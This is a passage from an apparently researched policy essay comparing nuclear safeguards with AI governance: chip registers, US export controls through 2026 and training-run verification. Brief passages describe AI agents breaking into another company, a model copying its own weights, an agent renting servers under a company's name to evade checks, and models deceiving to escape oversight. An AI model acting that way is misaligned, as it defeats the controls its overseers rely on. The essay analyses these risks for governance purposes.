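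The counterparts of seals and cameras are more useful. A company can monitor the traffic leaving its servers, limit how fast data can leave, and restrict who can read the files. These measures might catch an employee copying the files. If they fail, the company has no second chance to detect the theft, whereas the next inventory could still reveal missing plutonium after a thief got past the cameras.

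There is also less time to respond when model weights are stolen. The IAEA estimates that even a state that steals plutonium metal needs about a week to turn it into bomb parts. A thief who already has suitable hardware only has to load the weights. Recovering the stolen drive would not prove that the thief had made no other copies.

Inspection can also create a risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that counting explosives does not reduce their number, but "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". They are discussing cyber weapons, which lose their value once an opponent knows about them. Weights do not lose their value in quite the same way, but an inspector who can read them can copy them. A company could instead show a digital fingerprint of the file, which would protect the weights but prove only what was already known, that the company still had them.

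### Counting chips

Chips can be counted, like plutonium in numbered containers, because each is a separate object that can't be duplicated by copying a file. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands could supply the machines needed to print them. With so few manufacturers, a register could begin at the factory, before any chip reached a customer.

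Emery-Xu and colleagues describe such a register as a "dynamic ledger" of the chips used in certain kinds of training, perhaps with location trackers. They note that Google has patented a way to verify individual chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining a worldwide registry with chain-of-custody records and identity checks on buyers. With good records, the balance for chips should be zero, as it should for containers of plutonium. An owner who claimed that a chip had burned out would have to hand it in.

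An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares compute with uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the wider case for regulating compute, which rests on three of its properties. Authorities can detect compute, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. They can also keep people from getting it, and they can measure how much there is, which is much harder for data or ideas. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) takes a similar view and lists nationwide inventories of dual-use items as a task that nuclear and AI inspectors would probably share. Baker also thought that governments would accept less costly or intrusive checks for AI, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority at the time.

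The comparison is weaker here because inspectors can learn less from counting chips than from accounting for uranium. Uranium for a power station differs physically from uranium for a bomb, and instruments can measure the difference. A chip that has trained a dangerous model is physically the same as one that has trained a model for reading X-rays. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present.

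Time matters in a different way too. Ten kilograms of plutonium is still ten kilograms after a year in storage, but a chip keeps adding to the total of calculations for as long as it runs:

Training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, ten thousand chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and one thousand in about 289 days. So a limit on chips slows a developer, but it does not cap the size of the model unless somebody also knows what the chips are doing and for how long. Ansari finds that counters built into the chips to track this still need years of research, and that electricity use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other work such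 as climate simulation.

Hidden data centres pose the same problem as hidden enrichment plants. Inspectors could look for the data centres in electricity records and in infrared images, which show waste heat. This should work for the largest sites. But the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to figures that Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, and an ordinary office block can use more. Frontier training runs are now far larger, but a search that finds those could still miss one of BLOOM's size.

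Ansari also argues that chips covered by a treaty need only reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than make it impossible. That standard is sensible for deterring a government that fears exposure, but it gives less protection against someone who needs the chips for a few weeks and does not mind if inspectors find out afterwards.

### Designs for an AI agency

OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence proposed an IAEA for AI in a few sentences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives such an agency a larger role. National governments would regulate developers according to how much compute they use, for instance by requiring risk assessments, advance approval and reports from data centres. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national rules, and a nonproliferation agreement for advanced chips would support it. This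 is a realistic way to handle sovereignty, since governments would keep most of the authority over their own companies. But, as Ansari says of such plans generally, the checks depend on hardware features that do not yet exist in a form good enough for a treaty.

After comparing 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for AI rather than giving the job to the IAEA. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. They want the trigger to be automatic because governments rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful protector. It would also help if a system was misbehaving without its government's knowledge, because an inspection could begin without anyone being accused of cheating.

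They expect AI inspectors to be hard to recruit, because IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. By contrast, the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely hold in 2026.

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace relies most directly on the comparison with uranium. Members would share the benefits of AI, but any that broke the safety rules would risk losing access to chips and software. O'Keefe compares this power to exclude members with the regulation of highly enriched uranium, which underlies the nuclear system. He concedes the usual objection that AI has far more harmless uses than uranium, and notes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. He thinks the plan would probably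 work best if private companies did most of the AI development and governments regulated them in good faith.

O'Keefe recognises a problem with sharing benefits, which is that a country that receives chips and weights as its share keeps them if it leaves the agreement. Subsidised access to a model that stays on someone else's servers avoids this, but makes the country dependent on the supplier. For the supplier, giving away weights is worse than giving away chips, because the country could pass on copies and still have its own.

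O'Keefe also says that loss of control over AI agents is perhaps the most severe accidental risk, and that the theoretical ability to control them is still very limited. He proposes that members adopt common safety standards, but he leaves their content open because nobody knows how to solve all the safety problems.

The "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues would restrict advanced AI to a few powers, set norms for how those powers use it, and compensate everyone else. They favor nonproliferation because watching goods cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside a country, and the great powers would not have to open their own laboratories. They think this probably holds for AI hardware and may hold for software. The balance for weights, however, gives little reason for optimism about software.

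Their most useful argument is that whether NPT+ would be enough depends on whether the incentive to take dangerous risks falls as AI improves. That incentive fell with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, extra warheads added little, and the two could agree on limits. The equivalent for AI would be a way to build systems that reliably do what their makers intend, since powers that had such systems would have little reason to build riskier ones. If the incentive never falls, restricting AI to a few holders only reduces the number of powers taking those risks.

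As a hypothetical example, suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic loss of control, independently of the others. With twenty holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 87%. With five, it falls to about 39%, but over fifty years it rises to 92%. If each holder's annual risk instead halves every year, the cumulative risk for five holders stays below 10% indefinitely. Nonproliferation gives holders more time in both cases, but the world is fairly safe in the long run only if they learn to control what they have.

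### Open weights and cheaper training

A developer can also give up exclusive possession deliberately, by publishing the weights. A system designed to catch theft or diversion would have nothing to report, because publication is neither. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite BLOOM as an open model that came to compete with OpenAI's GPT-3. If a published model later turned out to be dangerous, its developer could take down the original file but could not recall the copies others had downloaded. An agreement that relied on possession would therefore have to apply before release, as Belfield's plan for regulating the release of models would.

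A chip register aimed at large training sites would miss most users of a published model, because far more people can run a model than can train one. Emery-Xu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training a frontier model took about $100 million worth of computing power, while using it could cost as little as a few cents each time.

The compute used to train the largest models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years according to Ansari (2026), and by a factor of 1.5 billion over 14 years according to Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). Both figures work out to a doubling about every five and a half months. This growth makes the leading developers easier to find, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability, so others can reach last year's abilities on less hardware.

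As a rough illustration, suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability starts at 10^25 FLOP and halves every year. After four years, the thousand chips would supply the required compute in 18 days instead of 289. Nuclear safeguards would be seriously weakened if the significant quantity of plutonium shrank at that rate.

Regulators therefore face pressure both to raise compute thresholds and to lower them. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because ordinary models increasingly cross the present one. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel that can quickly change the limit they propose, and they suggest adjusting it whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. Raising the threshold makes sense for watching the few largest developers, but keeping a particular ability from spreading requires lowering it, and it will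 eventually cover more chip owners than inspectors can keep up with. Developers can also stay under a fixed limit by training a small model on a large one's output, or by splitting a run between several computing providers.

### From possession to use

If every advanced chip had a working tracker and inspectors had found every large data centre, they could certify where the hardware was and who owned it. They could certify much less about the model weights. A company can prove that it has a copy, but it can only point to its security as evidence that nobody else does.

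With plutonium, the IAEA also infers how the material is used from where it is. This is reasonable because a bomb-maker has to remove the material and then work on it for at least several days before any harm occurs. An inspector who finds no diversion, declared or hidden, therefore has good grounds to say that the material is in peaceful use.

An AI agent can do harm without being diverted, because it can attack over a network from the data centre where it belongs. Knowing who possesses the system shows investigators whom to question, but not whether anyone ordered the attack or whether the owner could have stopped it by giving a different order.

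A register of chips would still be useful if an agent did not follow instructions, because a government that knows where the agent is running can cut the power. Cutting the power is a cruder form of control than command, since it can stop a system but not direct it. It also works only if somebody notices the problem in time and no other copy exists on hardware missing from the register.

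## Denial: export controls on chips and models

Governments use export controls to decide who may get the chips that a register only tracks. The United States is the most important supplier for AI because American companies design most advanced chips and the factories that make them depend on American technology.

### How a licence can cover a chip made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. Its main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), a score for computing power. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, has a TPP of about 16,000.

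Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the country it is going to, the recipient and the intended use. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. It normally approves those under a "presumption of approval", normally refuses those under a "presumption of denial", and decides the rest case by case.

American rules also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that they cover foreign goods with more than a minimal share of American content and some goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. The second provision is called the foreign direct product rule. Under it, a Taiwanese company that makes a chip with American tools may need a licence from Washington to sell it to a data centre in Singapore. Without this rule, the United States could deny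 only what it makes at home, and it makes fairly few advanced chips.

### From chips to model weights

BIS issued its first broad rules on AI chips in October 2022, aimed mainly at China. It tightened them a year later, after Nvidia had designed slower chips for the Chinese market that stayed just within the limits. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the purpose was to restrict China's access to critical technologies for modernising its military.

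BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide and added one for model weights. It treated buyers differently depending on where they were located and where their parent companies were headquartered. The chip numbers in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, which converted the Framework's TPP limits into H100s.

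| Destination | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies | No licence for most sales, once the buyer had signed a certificate | No licence for companies based there, if they stored the weights securely |
| Most other countries | Licence, normally granted up to about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027; orders of up to about 1,700 exempt | Licence, normally refused |
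| China, Russia, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

The weights threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European Union's. A middle-tier country using its full allocation of fifty thousand chips could have trained a model that reached it in about 58 days, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second. To address this, BIS separately barred approved data-centre operators from training models above the threshold outside the allied countries without permission. According to Mondaq, BIS did not think any existing model had crossed the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

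The foreign direct product rule applied to model weights too. In an example from Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that had trained a model in China on chips under US export controls would have needed a US licence to transfer the model to another Chinese company in China. It is hard to see how BIS could have detected such a transfer, let alone prevented it.

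Weights that a developer published were exempt. A company needed a licence to send its unpublished weights to a bank in Brazil, and BIS would normally refuse one, but the company could lawfully post the same weights online, where the bank could download them. Nuclear export controls have no comparable exemption for suppliers who give the material to anyone who wants it.

The operative text of BIS (2025) also set security rules for approved data centres. Operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices, limit how fast data could leave, vet their staff, and have either roving guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Twice a year they had to account for their chips, including any that had broken or gone missing. Some also had to show that they could verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing a chip's reply to a nearby server. A signal in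 optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server.

These rules would have produced part of a chip register without a treaty. The limits on outgoing data would also have slowed down a model that was copying its own weights to another computer, because they apply no matter who or what sends the file. But the nineteen paragraphs of guidelines did not require operators to test how a model behaves or to keep the ability to shut it down, so an operator could have met every limit on weights while an agent broke into another company.

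The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the Framework, two days before most companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Industry had objected from the start. An Nvidia vice president quoted in FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* wrote that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", though Nvidia also had many sales at stake. BIS did not enforce the Framework, but the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

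### The rules at the end of 2026

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips but can train large modern models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for the H200 and similar chips.

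The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The American government collects a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country.

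Beijing then became the main obstacle. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but they held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

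A day earlier, BIS had released a rule on remote access. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in a third country, and before the rule it was unsettled whether American export law covered this. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the Framework, including the licence requirement for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

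Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports. Separate restrictions cover the United Arab Emirates.

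BIS may lack the authority for some of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The details may also change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

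The government no longer has a general licence requirement for closed weights, but it has restricted particular models by writing to their developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for one of the models, Mythos 5.

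Mondaq calls it novel to treat a model itself as a controlled item, and access to it as an export. The episode also shows that denial has an advantage when a model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw access it has already given. Anthropic could do this to users worldwide, whereas a country cannot remotely switch off a reactor it has exported. The developer loses this advantage once someone else has the weights.

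### The dangers BIS had in mind

BIS explained in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, why the spread of advanced AI worried it. It wrote that better models would "enable malicious actors to engage in activities that pose profound risks". Citing American intelligence agencies, it then named these dangers:

- advanced military and intelligence applications;
- easier development of weapons of mass destruction by non-experts, for example with a model trained on chemical or biological data;
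- powerful offensive cyber operations;
- human rights violations, such as mass surveillance.

Loss of control is not on the list. In every case, a person or a government uses the model to do harm. A shorter list that BIS published with the rule follows the same pattern. BIS mentioned AI agents in the Federal Register passage, but as something that helps ordinary people write code and use scientific tools.

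The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) had already defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by the serious risks they could pose. These included helping people create weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber attacks, but also evading human control or oversight through deception. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS later used, had to report to the government on their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

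The difference between the two texts may reflect the law more than what officials believed. Export law gives BIS power over items that go to foreign places and foreign people. A model that deceives its American developer in an American data centre is not an export, so BIS had little reason to discuss it in an export rule. But after the order was revoked, export controls were one of the main ways the United States still restricted advanced AI, and they were written to address misuse by foreigners.

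The case for denial is that there is less danger when fewer parties have AI systems or the chips to build them. This holds for misuse by the party that is denied. If a hostile government wants an AI system to help it design a pathogen or attack a power grid, denying it both the system and the chips to build one reduces that danger. The argument is strongest if AI systems are obedient, because an obedient system would have done what the hostile government wanted.

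Denial does not cover the systems of developers who are allowed to have advanced chips and models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was running its own models in its own test, and no forbidden buyer had received anything. The same break-in could have happened if China had owned no advanced chips. Denial reduces the number of developers who might lose control of their systems, but it does not restrict the developers with the most capable systems.

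### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Denial also has to keep working against buyers who try to evade it. The oldest method is smuggling, usually through a company in a third country that orders chips for itself and passes them on. BIS chose the five countries in its November rule because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The Straits Times mentions an American investigation into possible chip smuggling to China. These actions suggest that officials take the problem seriously, but they don't show how many chips got through.

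Renting chips is simpler than smuggling them, but the November limit makes it hard to train a large model on rented chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule adds up capacity at linked sites, and a single training run needs its chips closely connected, so a company would struggle to get around the limit by renting just under it at several data centres. But a finished model can run as separate copies at separate sites, so a company with 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres could run many agents.

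The new customer checks could miss uncontrolled systems. A data centre must find out whether companies in the restricted countries own or control its customers. If an agent rented servers in the name of a Dutch company, the data centre could complete this check correctly and notice nothing odd. A check on who was giving the instructions might catch the agent, and would also be useful against human fraud.

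Distillation gets around controls on both chips and weights. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with its models. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the developer saves much of the cost of discovering what works and decides for itself which safeguards to include.

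The Framework's security rules show why this is hard to stop. They applied to any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months, and allowed access there only through a narrow, well-defined interface. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, extracting them in six months requires about 127 kilobytes per second. At that speed, a million answers of 1,000 words each, or about 6 gigabytes of text, could leave in 13 hours and provide a large set of training material. Operators can look for suspicious patterns of questions, but they cannot stop supplying answers, because they sell access to them, and the Framework expressly left such access legal.

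Denial has held China back to different degrees in chips and in models. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as still behind Nvidia's chips in absolute performance but increasingly good enough for national and commercial use. A lead in models can be shorter than a lead in chips, because distillation and published weights give some of the results of training to people who could not have afforded to do the training themselves.

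BIS had allowed for this in the Framework by exempting closed models from the licence requirement if they were trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. If a Chinese company had published a model as good as any in the world, the requirement would have covered almost no American weights.

### Whether denial buys safety

Supporters of denial can argue that it indirectly makes loss of control less likely. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend three months on extra safety tests and keep its lead, which it could not do if the rival were only a month behind. Denial also leaves fewer parties who would have to agree on safety rules. Going from twenty developers to five, for example, reduces the number of pairs who might distrust each other from 190 to ten.

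This depends on what the leader does with the time. A company could use its lead to test its systems more carefully or to build more powerful ones. American export law was not written to make the leader slow down. In the Framework, BIS quoted the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which holds that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in technology, and in the H200 rule it again referred to the need to maintain technological superiority.

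A US company's lead over its domestic rivals also often matters more than its lead over China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other, and export controls don't ease that competition because all three can buy the same chips. If OpenAI delays a model for safety tests, it may lose customers to Anthropic long before a Chinese company catches up.

Opponents argue that denial speeds up the race. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms worked harder on their own chips after the first bans, and that American officials eventually concluded that selling the H200 might slow that work. The evidence is mixed. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of the effort. When Washington relaxed the ban, Beijing held back imports and encouraged its companies to buy Chinese chips. By then, at least, relaxing the ban was not enough to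 end China's push for its own chips.

A separate Chinese chip industry would also make later agreements harder to verify. Inspectors keeping a chip register would need Beijing's permission to count the chips made in Chinese factories, and the United States would no longer have much to withhold if Beijing refused.

The effect on cooperation is harder to judge. China's commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" to the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), yet Trump was still due to meet President Xi Jinping that week. Denial might help negotiations, because a government that wants chips has a reason to make concessions to get them, as in O'Keefe's Chips for Peace.

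Washington has not used the H200 for that purpose. In return for licences, it asked for a tariff, protection for American customers, and checks on the chips and their users. It did not ask for commitments about how Chinese developers test or control their models, although it could have. BIS's security conditions in the Framework were detailed enough to require server rooms without windows, and it could write equally detailed conditions about testing agents and shutting them down. Those conditions would apply only to companies that need a licence, and an American developer training a model in the United States does not need one.

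## Verification: a state's conduct and a system's behaviour

A register shows where chips are and export licensing limits who may buy them, but neither shows what the owner does with them. Arms control inspectors dealt with a similar problem in the late 1980s, when they had to tell whether a closed canister held a banned Soviet missile or a permitted one.

According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union had three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty covered the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, so the Soviet Union could have hidden an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

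At the Votkinsk factory, which still assembled SS-25s, American inspectors weighed the rail cars that came out and used an imaging device to measure the length and diameter of the missile inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives the second stage of the SS-20 as 2.87 metres long and that of the SS-25 as 3.07 metres, a difference of only 20 centimetres. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and look into its open canister.

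At former SS-20 bases that now held SS-25s, inspectors measured the neutrons that warheads give off, which pass through a missile's canister. The SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern from the SS-25's one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team measured known missiles of both types in the summer of 1989. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. On later inspections, both sides accepted a missile as permitted if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. If the difference was larger, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for the Soviet side to open.

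The neutron measurement was crude, but it let inspectors answer the one question that mattered while revealing little else about the SS-25. The Soviet escorts watched every measurement and recorded the same data.

### Why states rarely accept inspectors

Arms control agreements are uncommon. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an agreement must meet two requirements that often conflict. Monitoring must reveal enough to make secret cheating likely to fail, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage.

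In their model, one state can arm in secret and another tries to find out. An agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer part of the savings as a reward for compliance. The other state will comply only if the reward it could lose outweighs what it could gain by cheating. Without inspections, and leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, this means:

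[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that spies or satellites detect work that has not yet succeeded. S is the total savings, G is how much better off a state is with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the secret work. With S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and λ = 10%, the agreement holds if τ is at least about 22%. If faster secret work raises λ to 20%, τ has to be at least about 63%. For AI, better algorithms would have this effect, since they shorten the time a secret project needs.

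Inspections raise τ, but they also let inspectors learn things unrelated to banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government may refuse to admit inspectors in order to protect other secrets, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

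Some agreements avoided the problem because they did not need inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. For the 1987 missile treaty, which did need inspectors, the United States first proposed letting them go anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final version limited inspectors to agreed places and methods, which Coe and Vaynman think made it acceptable.

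The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features of a technology that affect how severe this trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated the technology is, the more unrelated secrets a close look reveals. Daley (2026) applies both features to AI in *Proving the Negative*.

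A missile in a silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses. An enrichment plant is harder to judge because it can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of the country's military or economy. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspecting the factory around it may expose trade secrets. Daley places the computing clusters that train advanced AI between missiles and biology. They are big and conspicuous, but a single cluster can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors can therefore verify fairly easily that a cluster exists, but it is much harder for them to verify what it is computing without learning things its owner has good reason to hide.

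### From Shavit's scheme to six layers

The history of nuclear verification gives some grounds for optimism. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker reviews how governments verified nonproliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. The strongest system for each type of agreement has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Undetected violations would not appear in this record, but the treaties have had decades of scrutiny.

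Each of these strong systems replaced a weaker one. The IAEA's early safeguards missed undeclared sites, and the agency strengthened them after Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Baker concluded that governments should start with a limited system for AI that they can extend quickly when the political will exists, and meanwhile fund research into ways of inspecting chips without exposing what is on them.

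For the technical side, Baker relied on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published the same year. Each AI chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was processing, and the developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would sample chips, read the fingerprints, and rerun parts of the recorded training to see whether the results matched.

Sampling makes verification practical because a large training run leaves traces on thousands of chips. If 1% of a country's chips had been used in an undeclared run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

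Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea beyond the chip. The working paper, based on published research and 18 expert interviews, divides the problem into four parts. Inspectors need to know that a declared model was trained as claimed, that it has the properties the rules require, that nobody used known data centres for anything else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever part had the weakest checks, so strong checks on the other three would not make up for it.

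The paper then describes six layers of verification, each of which would address all four parts and could in principle work alone. Under an imagined agreement, developers must declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP and test the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. One developer declares a run on 20,000 chips for 100 days. At the rate used earlier for an advanced chip, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run uses about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

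| Layer | What it could establish about the run | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into the chips | Which software the chips ran and what they did | Some features are already common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems, including suppliers that the other side does not trust |
| Network taps between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared run | Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the devices and the analysis need development |
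| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Whether the total amount of computing matches the declaration | Could be added to existing chips, but needs new analysis and trusted computers to do it |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether any employee knows of undeclared work | Could start soon, but depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree with each other and with the records | Could start soon, but depends on how well people can lie |
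| National intelligence | Whether there are signs of hidden runs or data centres | Already exists, but third parties can't easily check it |

The sensors would allow bookkeeping like that for plutonium. Inspectors would estimate the cluster's total computing from its power use and subtract what the developer had declared. If the estimate is accurate to within 10%, up to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP could go unnoticed, which is less than the agreement's threshold. But if it is accurate only to within 20%, an undeclared run of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could go unnoticed. Larger data centres need more accurate sensors, because at a site five times as large, even an estimate accurate to within 10% could miss 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

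A matching total would still not prove that the developer trained the model it declared. To check this, inspectors would rerun selected parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted. If the declared data and code produced the recorded results, the inspectors would have good evidence of where the weights came from. The method works only if computations can be repeated closely enough. Baker and colleagues also list detecting fake data and code as an unsolved problem.

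Simpler forms of monitoring already exist. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but this was on cloud services whose users were not trying to deceive anyone. Nvidia's H100 contains counters that track its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary.

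Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, the meters would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

The speed of detection also matters because, as Daley points out, inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provide information but not a warning. The sensors and taps could raise an alarm during the 100 days, but a rerun after training could not.

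The last check is the required test for dangerous abilities. Verification could show that the tested model was the one the developer had trained and that the reported score was genuine. But Baker and colleagues say they do not address whether such tests measure the right thing. They describe existing tests as limited and treat writing effective rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

The scheme also leaves out small-scale computing. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as thousands of advanced chips running for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users. They acknowledge that a frontier model may not need such a large deployment to be dangerous. The chip features and network taps might also cover small deployments, but the other four layers probably could not.

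### How much verification is enough

In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley notes that neither came from seismology. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

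Daley expects the same dispute over AI and thinks it could reinforce itself. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Fear of spying leads each government to restrict what monitors can see. Domestic opponents use the resulting uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and these increase the fear of spying.

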